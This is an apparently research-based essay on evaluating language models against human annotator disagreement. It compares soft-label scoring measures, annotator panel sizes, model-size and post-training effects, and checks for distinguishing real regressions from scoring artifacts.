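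Cross-entropy has drawbacks. As with any log loss, one confident mistake can make it infinite, and even a perfect match scores worse on items people disagree about. The best 2023 entries scored 0.185 on ConvAbuse, where annotators agreed completely on 86% of items, and 0.472 on a set of tweets where they agreed completely on 42%. Because agreement differed so much, we can't tell from these scores which dataset the systems handled better.

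On rating scales, Wasserstein distance has a clear advantage over cross-entropy, which treats ratings of 2 and 6 as equally wrong when the annotator gave 1.

The lowest possible cross-entropy varies with the labels, but it is the same for every system on a given dataset, so it can't change the ranking. And because cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the observed shares, its expected value equals its value against the true shares, however few people labelled the item. Switching to Manhattan distance made scores easier to read, but it lacks this property and so sometimes favours the wrong system.

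Euclidean distance, the other measure that Rizzi and colleagues preferred, would not have avoided the problem, because with two possible labels it equals Manhattan distance divided by √2. Squaring the Euclidean distance before averaging avoids the problem. Squared distance is zero when the model matches the soft label, has an upper limit, and ranks models correctly in expectation.

Wasserstein distance has the same weakness as Manhattan distance, because it adds up absolute differences between running totals. If 85% of people would rate a reply 1 for sarcasm and 15% would rate it 2, four raters will all give it 1 about 52% of the time, so the best prediction under Wasserstein distance is 1 with complete certainty. Squaring these differences before adding them also fixes this weakness, and gives the discrete version of the continuous ranked probability score.

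The same four annotators labelled every item in the paraphrase and NLI datasets, so their answers could be treated as the target and not as a sample from a wider population. This would justify the LeWiDi measures only for a system that can predict the four answers with certainty. Suppose a system gives each annotator an independent 15% chance of calling a pair a contradiction. The expected share of contradiction labels is then 15%, but the system will get a better Manhattan score on average by reporting zero.

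The defence is weaker for the irony dataset, where about five people from a pool of 506 labelled each item. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, the top two teams overall, built their soft labels by adding up predictions for individual annotators. If those predictions were single labels rather than probabilities, a 15% chance of "ironic" would have become "not ironic" for every annotator, which would often have improved the team's score under Manhattan distance. It is unclear how much this affected the ranking, but the organisers released the test labels, so anyone with the teams' predictions could rescore them using squared distance.

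### How many annotators a model needs to learn from

The number of annotators also matters in training. Kohli fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items. One version trained on majority labels alone, and the others trained on soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 annotators. Kohli then compared each version's probabilities on 467 other items with the share of all 100 annotators who chose each label. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-person soft labels each panel size achieved.

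| Annotators per training item | KL divergence (lower is better) | Improvement | Entropy correlation (higher is better) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

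KL divergence had nearly levelled off at 10 annotators, while entropy correlation needed between 20 and 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most common label, which a few people are enough to estimate, while entropy depends on the whole distribution, including the rarer labels. Similarly, in a dataset of conversations rated for safety, three annotators were enough for 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of that in entropy correlation.

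Adjusting the vote counts can provide some of the gain from extra annotators without recruiting any. With ten annotators, adding a third of a vote to each of the three labels before calculating the shares brought KL divergence to 0.137, about as good as training on all 100, but did not significantly improve entropy correlation.

These annotator counts apply to training and don't show that ten people per item are enough for a test. In the experiment behind the table, Kohli scored the models against all 100 annotators and also used all 100 to decide when to stop training. A separate calculation in the same study is more relevant to testing. The correlation between the entropy of a three-person soft label and that of the 100-person label was only 0.44. It rose to 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with 20. A model whose entropy matched that of the 100 people exactly would therefore get a correlation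 of 0.44 on a test with three annotators per item. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model was bad at predicting which items divide people.

### More items or more people per item

*Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide a fixed number of test labels among items. Korn and Welty (2026) present it as a guide for test designers in *Building better AI benchmarks*. The researchers simulated a panel of human raters and two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and looked for the divisions that would reliably reveal the better model. They based the simulations on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive language.

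According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the best way to divide labels between items and raters depended on the measure. Accuracy against the majority label worked best with many items and a few raters each. Total variation distance, which needed the fewest labels overall, worked better with fewer items and many more raters each. About 1,000 labels were often enough if divided well, generally with more than ten raters per item. An earlier study using a similar simulator, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than a smaller number at the same total cost.

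These simulations treated ratings on different items as independent, but one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater pushes all of them in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by resampling real raters along with their habits. On a toxicity dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to detect the worse model rose from 500 to 2,500 when measuring accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when measuring the average difference in label shares.

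On a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, the average difference in label shares needed 1,000 labels to tell the better model from the worse one, and the result was clearest with 100 labels on each of ten items. Ten items were enough because 30% of the worse model's answers had been randomly changed, a fault that would be visible on almost any item. Two real models that differ mainly on, say, sarcasm would need more items. The worse model was also noisier than people, not more certain, so these results don't cover the overconfident model that Manhattan distance can favour.

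For squared distance, the best division is quite different. Suppose a test has N items, each with n labels from different people, and the aim is to find which of two models is closer to people on average. The difference between the models' squared distances on an item depends on the soft label only through a weighted sum of its shares. The variance of the average difference is therefore

(V_items + V_people/n)/N,

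where V_items is how much the true difference varies between items, and V_people is how much the result for one item varies with the person who labels it. With a fixed budget of B = N × n labels, this equals (n × V_items + V_people)/B, which is smallest when n = 1. If the two variances are equal, 100 items with ten labels each give 5.5 times the variance of 1,000 items with one label each.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a different test, where people rate the systems' outputs directly. Rankings from one rating per document were consistently more stable than rankings from two ratings on half as many documents.

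The simulations favour larger panels partly because each simulated model gives only as many answers per item as there are raters. With one rater, the model's distribution is a single answer. A language model that reports its probabilities doesn't have this problem. The choice of measure also matters, because total variation distance, unlike squared distance, needs a large panel to bring the median close to the true share.

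Collecting one label per item assumes that labels are the only expense in adding new items, and it works only if many different people do the labelling. It also can't identify the contested items, which matter most for the claim about larger models. Researchers who want to study those items separately need several labels per item to find them and fresh labels to score them, because a small panel may split by chance. ChaosNLI has both for its SNLI and MNLI items, which were chosen using their original five votes and then labelled by 100 new people.

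## Do larger models match human disagreement more closely?

The second premise is that the larger model's label probabilities are closer to the human label distribution than the smaller model's. A study supports the whole claim only if it finds, on the same outputs, that a larger model matches people better than a smaller one but is less accurate. Most studies find only part of this pattern. More often, accuracy improves along with the match to human labels.

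### From fine-tuned models to base models

Nie and colleagues trained their models on more than 900,000 NLI pairs with one label per pair. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa matched people slightly less closely than the base versions. BERT's Jensen–Shannon distance from people was 0.306 for the base version and 0.315 for the large one. Giving every label a probability of one third would have scored 0.302, and two separate groups of 100 people were only 0.070 apart. Every model was therefore about as far from people as an uninformed guess, so their ranking means little.

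On the other two parts of ChaosNLI, the large version of each model had the smaller Jensen–Shannon distance, but by KL divergence it was further from people in four of the six comparisons. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the large models may have been closer on most items and badly overconfident on a few. Accuracy rose with size in all nine comparisons, so in none of them was the larger model closer to people but less accurate. The nearest case involves a smaller model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest KL divergence and the lowest accuracy of all the models on the SNLI and MNLI parts.

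Madaan and colleagues found that, among newer models, larger ones matched human disagreement more closely. They tested three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models, all base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model saw a few solved examples, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the answer letters with the share of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators who chose each answer. Larger models had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from people, but even the best were much further from people than one group of people is from another.

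The two studies may disagree because their models were trained differently. Training on a single label per pair pushes a model towards certainty, and a larger model can fit those labels more closely. A base model hasn't had this training. But the studies also used different kinds of model and different ways of asking, so this is only a plausible guess.

Madaan and colleagues also trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models from scratch, and found that divergence from people fell steadily during training. The smaller model's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI never rose above chance. A model that can't do the task can still reduce its divergence by spreading its probability more evenly across the labels, without learning which items people disagree on.

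The old gold labels understated the larger models' advantage in accuracy but did not reverse it. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, relabelling the items with the 100-person majority raised Llama 70B's accuracy by almost 10 points, but the 8B model's only from 49.5% to 51.0%. The gap between them doubled to nearly 17 points. But relabelling doesn't always help the larger model. It put Mistral 7B ahead of Mixtral 8x7B, and on the SNLI part it lowered Llama 70B's score by 1.9 points while the 8B model's hardly changed.

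Within either family, accuracy on the original labels fell with size only once, when Llama 405B scored slightly below Llama 70B on the part about explanations. If the general trend in divergence holds for this pair, the larger model matched human disagreement more closely but scored as less accurate. The drop is only about 13 of 1,532 items, though, and could easily be chance.

### Five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters

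Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They described the annotators' instructions to each model and asked what share of annotators would give an item the positive label, such as "hate speech". The items came from the Gab Hate Corpus, GoEmotions and HelpSteer2, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. They split GoEmotions into three tasks, on whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion, making five datasets in all.

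They tested models of 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters in three modes: chat models that answered at once, chat models that first wrote out their reasoning (chain of thought), and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. They ran each mode with and without five solved examples in the prompt. Five datasets, three modes and two kinds of prompt give 30 settings, each with one result per model size.

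Ni and colleagues measured match in two ways on 1,000 random items per dataset. The first is the average absolute difference between the model's stated share and the observed share. The second is the correlation, across items, between the variance of annotators' answers and the variance implied by the model's stated share, which shows how well the model identifies the items that divide people. If a share p of annotators chose the positive label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. Like entropy correlation, this measure does not depend on which label the model favours.

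For the majority label, they used F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is twice the number of correctly identified positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false positives and the missed positives. It leaves out items correctly labeled negative, so F1 and accuracy can move in different directions.

They also built a contested subset of 200 items per dataset. On each of these items, at least two annotators rejected the majority label, and the minority's share was between a third and a half. For each setting, they then correlated performance with the logarithm of model size.

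| Measure | Settings in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| F1 on the majority label, random items | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Correlation with human variance, random items | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Difference from the human share, random items | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Difference from the human share, contested items | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

Size therefore helped most with predicting the majority and least with matching people on contested items, which matter most for the claim. On these items, larger models matched people better in eight of the ten settings with reasoning models, but in only three of the ten where chat models wrote out their reasoning first.

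On negative emotions, larger models matched human disagreement less closely on both measures in all six settings, even though their F1 improved in five of them. A test scored only on majority labels would have shown improvement in those five settings and missed the decline.

These trends are weak. Each correlation rests on only five models, so it has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only five of the 120 correlations do, roughly the number expected by chance, though all five point towards improvement. Some of the apparent effect of size may also be a difference between developers, because the chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters are versions of Llama, those with 14 and 32 billion are versions of Qwen, and the largest is DeepSeek-V3.

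Increasing model size also didn't bring the models close to the human label shares. On the contested items, the observed share always lies between one third and two thirds, so answering "50%" every time would give an average error of at most 0.167. The average error across the five sizes exceeded 0.167 in every mode and on every dataset. This comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told that the researchers had selected the items for disagreement. On the contested positive-emotion items, the lowest average error from any language model was 0.178, from the 8-billion-parameter model. ModernBERT, a far smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on the human label shares of other items, reached 0.148.

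### Two settings where match rose and F1 fell

F1 fell as models got larger in four of the 30 settings. In two of the four, both measures of match to human disagreement improved on the random items, as the claim requires. In a third, one measure improved and the other got worse, and in the fourth, both got worse.

The first of these is HelpSteer2, with examples in the prompt and chat models that wrote out their reasoning. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with human variance rose from 0.067 to 0.164 and the average error fell from 0.297 to 0.271. F1 fell from 0.692 to 0.686, a change too small to mean anything on 1,000 items. In the same setting, the larger model matched people less closely on the contested items, where they disagreed most, with the average error rising from 0.254 to 0.288.

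The second is positive emotions, with examples in the prompt and reasoning models.

| Parameters | Correlation with human variance | Average error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.546 |
| 14 billion | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.608 |
| 32 billion | 0.247 | 0.205 | 0.610 |
| 70 billion | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| 671 billion | 0.252 | 0.206 | About 0.51 |

F1 rose with model size up to 70 billion parameters, so the negative trend comes entirely from the largest model. Compared with the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest model was slightly closer to people on random items and clearly closer on contested ones, where its error was 0.218 against 0.272. But its F1, worked out from the average over the five models, was about 0.17 lower. This is the closest the study comes to the full pattern, with match and F1 both calculated from the same stated percentages.

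The drop in F1 may not be due to size. The 671-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.649 when the prompt contained no examples, so most of the drop appeared only when examples were added. Without examples, it was also further from people than the 70-billion-parameter model on both measures. F1 excludes any item for which a model gives exactly 50%, so two models' scores can be based on different items, and a model that often answers 50% is scored on fewer items.

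A modest shift in the percentages might produce such a drop. As with near ties, a model that consistently gives slightly low percentages could miss many positives while still matching people fairly closely. Ni and colleagues have released the individual answers, so readers could check whether this happened here.

### Captions and photographs

Riedler and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested several sizes of model from the same families. They tested 13 models that can read images, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, on both the caption and photograph versions of the 225 items from VariNLI-VE. They used each model's probabilities for the answer letters to calculate its accuracy against the new majority labels and its distance from the annotators' label shares.

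The five model families give nine pairs of a smaller and a larger model, leaving out one variant, Molmo2-O. Each pair is compared separately on captions and photographs, for a total of 18 comparisons. The table uses total variation distance.

| | Larger model closer to people | Larger model further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model more accurate | 13 | 1 |
| Larger model less accurate | 1 | 3 |

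Accuracy and how closely a model matched human disagreement clearly tended to move together, although the comparisons overlap because two of the families have three sizes each. For example, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on captions rose from 70.1% to 91.4% between 2 and 8 billion parameters, while its distance from people fell from 0.337 to 0.197. When a larger model lost accuracy, it was usually further from people too.

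Only InternVL3.5 on photographs showed the full pattern, in which a larger model is less accurate but matches people more closely. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 58.5%, and its distance from people fell from 0.392 to 0.388. Both changes are small, and the drop in accuracy amounts to two photographs out of 217. The 4-billion-parameter model was worse than both on both measures, so there is no steady trend with size.

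In a few more cases, the larger model matched people more closely but was less accurate on items whose majority label for the photograph was neutral. On the captions for these items, the larger LLaVA-OneVision model was closer to people than the smaller one (0.203 against 0.226) but got 70 of 80 right, compared with 73 for the smaller model. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the photographs, where the 12-billion-parameter model got three fewer right than the 4-billion-parameter model. With this many comparisons, some differences of three items would be expected by chance. Each item also had only five annotators, and with so few, total variation distance can favour an overconfident model.

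*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tests whether image classifiers are unsure about the pictures that people disagree on. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight fairly small classifiers for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10H, which contains tiny photographs, and FER+, which contains faces that people labelled by emotion. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models chose the same label while people did not.

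The second result is less bad than it sounds, partly because a CIFAR-10H photograph counts as dividing people if just one of the roughly 51 people who labelled it disagreed with the rest, and that one vote may be a slip. The count also uses only each model's top choice, so eight models that each gave "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% would count as unanimous. The study doesn't compare how closely models of different sizes match human disagreement, so it is evidence about models in general, not about whether larger ones do better.

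### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The studies above don't all measure the same thing, because there are at least three ways to get label probabilities from a language model:

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads the probability that the model gives to each answer letter as its next piece of text. Madaan and colleagues and Riedler and colleagues did this.
- **Repeated sampling.** The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. If the model answers immediately with a letter, at a temperature of 1, the counts approach the token probabilities. If it reasons first, they also reflect how much the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.
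- **Stated percentages.** The researcher asks what share of people would choose each label, and the model writes a number. Most of the results from Ni and colleagues are of this kind.

A stated percentage is an estimate of how other people would answer, while the first two methods show how the model itself would. Someone who is sure a comment is offensive can still estimate correctly that 40% of people would disagree, and a model can do the same.

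The choice of method can reverse the apparent effect of model size. The following table gives the chat models' average error on contested posts from the Gab Hate Corpus when they were given no examples and did not write out their reasoning. Because of the cost, Ni and colleagues did not sample from the largest model.

| Parameters | Stated percentages | Ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.317 | 0.333 |
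| 14 billion | 0.293 | 0.476 |
| 32 billion | 0.240 | 0.469 |
| 70 billion | 0.262 | 0.478 |

The larger models were closer to people than the smallest one when they stated percentages, but much further away when their answers were sampled. In the same mode, the smallest model was also the closest under sampling on the other four datasets, with or without examples.

Part of this comes from the prompt, which in the sampling version asked for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that did exactly as asked would give the same answer every time, leading to errors of around one half on contested items. The smallest model may look closest to people only because its answers were less consistent. Taking only ten samples also adds noise, but not enough to explain errors this large. If a model matched an even split exactly, ten random draws would give an average error of about 0.12.

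The question put to the model has a similar effect on the scores. Across 120 comparisons of the two methods, stated percentages were closer to the human share on random items 92.5% of the time, but gave the higher F1 only 28.3% of the time. For example, when the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model judged HelpSteer2 items without examples, switching from sampling to stated percentages reduced its average error from 0.278 to 0.230 and its F1 from 0.751 to 0.722. A closer match with a lower F1 is therefore common, but here it comes from asking the same model two different questions. A researcher who used sampling for a small model and stated percentages for a large one could mistake the effect of the question for an effect of model size.

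### What training after pretraining does

Most people use models that were first trained to predict text and then trained further to follow requests. This further training, called instruction tuning, usually uses examples of good answers and then people's preferences between answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that instruction tuning makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt much less varied.

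They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, one choice per call, and it chose A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. On some of their tests, the model's top answer was over a million times as probable as the second, a gap of more than 14 in natural log probability. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the service's maximum is 2.

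Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five such targets. The figures are average total variation distances from the requested distribution.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

OLMo-2's developers released a version of the model from each stage of training, and the error rose at every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on large amounts of text without instructions, mostly code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's.

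In another test, the researchers added different proportions of the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights, up to 125%. The more of the change they added, the larger the error became. This is good evidence that the tuning itself causes the increase in error, at least for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, where matching base and tuned versions were available.

The tuned models could still describe distributions that they failed to sample from. This proves little for the artificial targets, because the prompt contains the numbers. A test with 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center is more informative. When GPT-4o answered as 100 imaginary respondents, the total variation distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.46. When it estimated the share of people who would give each answer, the distance was 0.22.

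In 57% of the cases that Jang and colleagues repeated, an imaginary respondent gave the same answer all 50 times. A real respondent might do so too, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The more serious problem is that the 100 respondents together did not reproduce the spread of opinion. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance to 0.36.

A tuned model whose repeated answers hardly vary will lose little accuracy to random sampling on contested items, but its answers will also no longer reflect how much people disagree. Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, so their finding that larger models have lower divergence may not hold for the tuned versions that people use.

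Reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, typically to a mathematics or coding problem. Ni and colleagues compared these models with chat models of the same size in 50 settings, using the percentages the models stated. On contested items, the reasoning models were closer to people in only 18% of settings, and forcing them to think for longer didn't reliably help. Chat models were usually closer to people when they wrote out their reasoning first, so the harm probably comes from the training rather than from reasoning itself.

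On random items, the reasoning models had the smaller average error in 62% of settings. People largely agree on most of these items, so confident answers do well. Many of the items also have only four or five annotators, which may have made the reasoning models look better than they are.

Ni and colleagues read 40 of the Gab posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 differed most. R1 mostly applied the annotation guidelines as if everyone would read them the same way, while V3 more often accounted for how people with different backgrounds might react. When a post attacked "the left", R1 did not count this as targeting a protected group, but V3 reasoned that people on the left might find it offensive. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 in 87.5% of the cases.

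Predicting more disagreement is not always better. For a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA", which none of the annotators called hate speech, a reasoning model estimated that 30% would and its chat counterpart estimated 60%. It is also somewhat uncertain how far reinforcement learning itself is responsible, because only the largest of the five reasoning models was trained with it directly. The other four are smaller models trained to imitate the largest model's output.

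Post-training can improve a model's match with human disagreement as well as worsen it. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the answer shares from surveys of political opinion. On questions it had not seen, the trained model's average Wasserstein distance from the public was 0.13, while the original model's was 0.22 across the whole dataset. Adjusting the original model's temperature lowered the distance only to 0.17.

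After this training, the model got fewer answers right on almost all of the 15 topics that Jo shows from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with one correct answer per question. This drop differs from the trade-off in the claim because Jo measured the match with people on opinion surveys, which have no wrong answers, and accuracy on MMLU, which does not measure disagreement. Jo suggests that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in other tests. A closer match does not have to reduce accuracy elsewhere. When Jo trained the same model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it matched people's answers better and its MMLU results improved.

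### Advice on which people are split

The tests so far mostly use models that are small or no longer among the strongest. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including frontier models. They wrote 2,262 short scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a choice between two actions, one of which shows more of a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For each scenario, ten people chose the action they thought was better. Each model gave 20 free-text answers at a temperature of 1, and another language model sorted them by the action they recommended.

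In scenarios where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the closed models and those with at least 120 billion parameters sided with the consensus much more often than models with fewer than 25 billion. Many of those smaller models did no better than chance. Some frontier models still recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of these scenarios.

Where people were evenly split, models of every size usually repeated the same advice. On average, more than 91% of a model's 20 answers recommended the same action, and many models were close to 50 percentage points away from the human split, the largest gap possible in such a scenario. Combining one answer from each of ten models from different families did not reproduce the human disagreement, since on average more than 83% of those answers still recommended the same action.

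Larger models agreed more closely with people where people shared a view, but even the strongest models failed to reflect the split where people disagreed. This is the opposite of what the second premise requires. The test can't show the full pattern, because an evenly split scenario has no majority label for a model to lose points on.

The instructions account for some of the uniformity. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action and not to recommend both, so a model that would normally have laid out both options had to choose. They don't argue that an assistant should vary its advice at random to match the population. The test measures what models recommend, so it doesn't show how well the same models could estimate the share of people who would choose each action. On the survey questions, GPT-4o came much closer to people when it estimated these shares than when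 it answered on their behalf.

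## Telling a genuine regression from a scoring artifact

When a larger model scores below a smaller one, it may have lost ability, the way the test is scored may have lowered its result, or both. The six checks below help tell these apart. They need both models' answers and label probabilities for the same items, and labels from many people.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 100 people have labelled each of them. They all agree on 700 items and split 60 to 40 between two labels on the other 300. The gold labels are older and come from panels of five. The test compares each model's most probable label with the gold label.

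| Items | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 700 unanimous | 95% (665 items) | 97% (679 items) |
| 300 contested | 70% (210 items) | 58% (174 items) |
| All 1,000 | 87.5% | 85.3% |

| Check | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the models item by item | If chance could easily produce the drop, there may be nothing to explain. |
| 2. Ask for short answers in one format, and reorder the options | If the drop disappears, the prompt or format caused it. |
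| 3. Split the items by how much people disagree | A drop where people agree favours a regression. A drop only on contested items fits either verdict. |
| 4. Rescore against a large panel's majority and against individual people | Winning both comparisons favours an artifact, and losing both favours a regression. Winning only one is a mixed result. |
| 5. Flatten the small model's probabilities | If the large model then no longer matches people better, its advantage was only lower confidence. |
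| 6. Measure how well two groups of people match each other | If people score as low as the large model, its score is no sign of lost ability. If they score much higher, part of its shortfall is real. |

### Pairing the items

Both models answered the same items, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the small model was right on 61 and the large one on 39. By the exact form of McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if the models were equally accurate. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of items would give about 15%, which could lead someone to dismiss a real drop.

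Whether chance could plausibly explain the drop in accuracy depends on how often the models differ. If they had differed on 250 items, split 136 to 114, accuracy would have fallen by the same 2.2 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to look for inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. It tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. In 375 cases, a larger model got at least five fewer questions right in some category than a smaller model from the same family. A one-sided McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 133 of these cases.

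Those probabilities are hard to interpret because the 375 cases were selected from 10,434 comparisons for meeting the threshold. Some reversals would turn up by chance in a search that large, which is why Saxena and colleagues call their tests exploratory. Anyone who notices one drop among many comparisons should confirm it on new items.

When a model's answers vary between runs, how you combine the runs also matters. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT, a small Arabic language model they had fine-tuned, at judging whether YouTube comments were sexist. When they averaged the scores of separate runs, GPT-5.6 Terra led by 0.028 in F1, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.053. When they first combined the runs into one decision per comment, the lead was 0.023 and the interval included zero. It is best to choose the method before seeing the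 results.

### Answer length, format and option order

Large models may lose points by writing too much. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with more than 70 billion.

Hakim then gave these problems to seven models with and without a word limit (50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension). The limit raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' by about 3 points, so the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

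The effect of the limit differed between benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7. On science questions from MMLU, they went from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap hardly changed (23.5 points without the limit and 24.3 with it). Hakim suggests that the extra words are useful on BoolQ because its questions require connecting several sentences.

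Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, partly because the experiment used large models that strongly tended to over-elaborate. The reduction may also be exaggerated because Hakim picked problems that large models tended to get wrong, and almost any change of prompt would probably have corrected some of those answers. But the same choice of problems favoured the small models, which lost only 3 points under the new prompt, so brevity probably had some effect of its own.

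Long answers can't explain all inverse scaling. Saxena and colleagues asked for only the letter of the chosen option, or a concise answer where there were no options, and turned off the models' thinking modes. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion-parameter version by 39.4 points on 71 questions about basic economics. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL scored 84.0% with 4 billion parameters and 60.0% with 30 billion. (The larger Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but 193 of the 375 cases involve only models that use all of theirs.)

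Eight of the ten strongest cases came from BLINK, a test of visual perception that includes the jigsaw task. For six of them, Saxena and colleagues report that the smaller model scored higher under every order of the answer options they tried. A jigsaw piece either fits or doesn't, so human disagreement is unlikely to explain these drops, and at least some of them are probably genuine regressions.

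If a drop disappears with short answers or reordered options, the model has not lost the ability, but human disagreement did not cause the drop either. If the drop remains under the new prompt, the later checks should use the new answers. In the example, we assume that the large model still scores 85.3%.

### Splitting the items by disagreement

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, avoided the problem by making sure people agreed on the answers. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that crowd workers checked at least 50 random examples from each of the 11 winning tasks and agreed with the labels on 98% to 100% of them.

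The check was necessary because wrong labels can easily produce inverse scaling. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in a set of simple questions, the models that knew the most would score the lowest. Even if a sample of 50 shows no disagreements, up to about 6% of the task's labels could still be wrong, but that is too few to explain a large drop.

One winning task asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the spelling, which is a genuine failure because people agree about what the task requires. But such a failure need not persist, since performance on several of the winning tasks improved again in still larger models.

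In the invented example, the large model does better on the unanimous items, so it has not become worse in general. The whole drop comes from the contested items, which is consistent with a scoring artifact. But a genuine regression could produce the same pattern, because accuracy on contested items doesn't reliably distinguish good judgment from bad.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a biased coin. If each expert has a probability p of choosing the majority label, an expert's expected accuracy is also p, however skilled the experts are. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five radiologists as the gold label and scoring three other radiologists against it. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two.

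Models can even appear to overtake people when the analysis moves from agreed cases to split ones. On X-rays where the five agreed about whether a medical device was present, the three radiologists had an average F1 of 0.98, more than 0.22 above both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the five were split, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models tested averaged 0.76. The order reversed because the gold label was a poor guide to skill on the split images, not because the models were better than the radiologists at reading them.

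The large model's 58% is just as ambiguous. On an item that splits 60/40, a randomly chosen person would match a five-person panel's gold label about 54% of the time, so 58% doesn't show that the model is incompetent. But it is also only 8 points above the 50% that a coin toss between the two labels would score.

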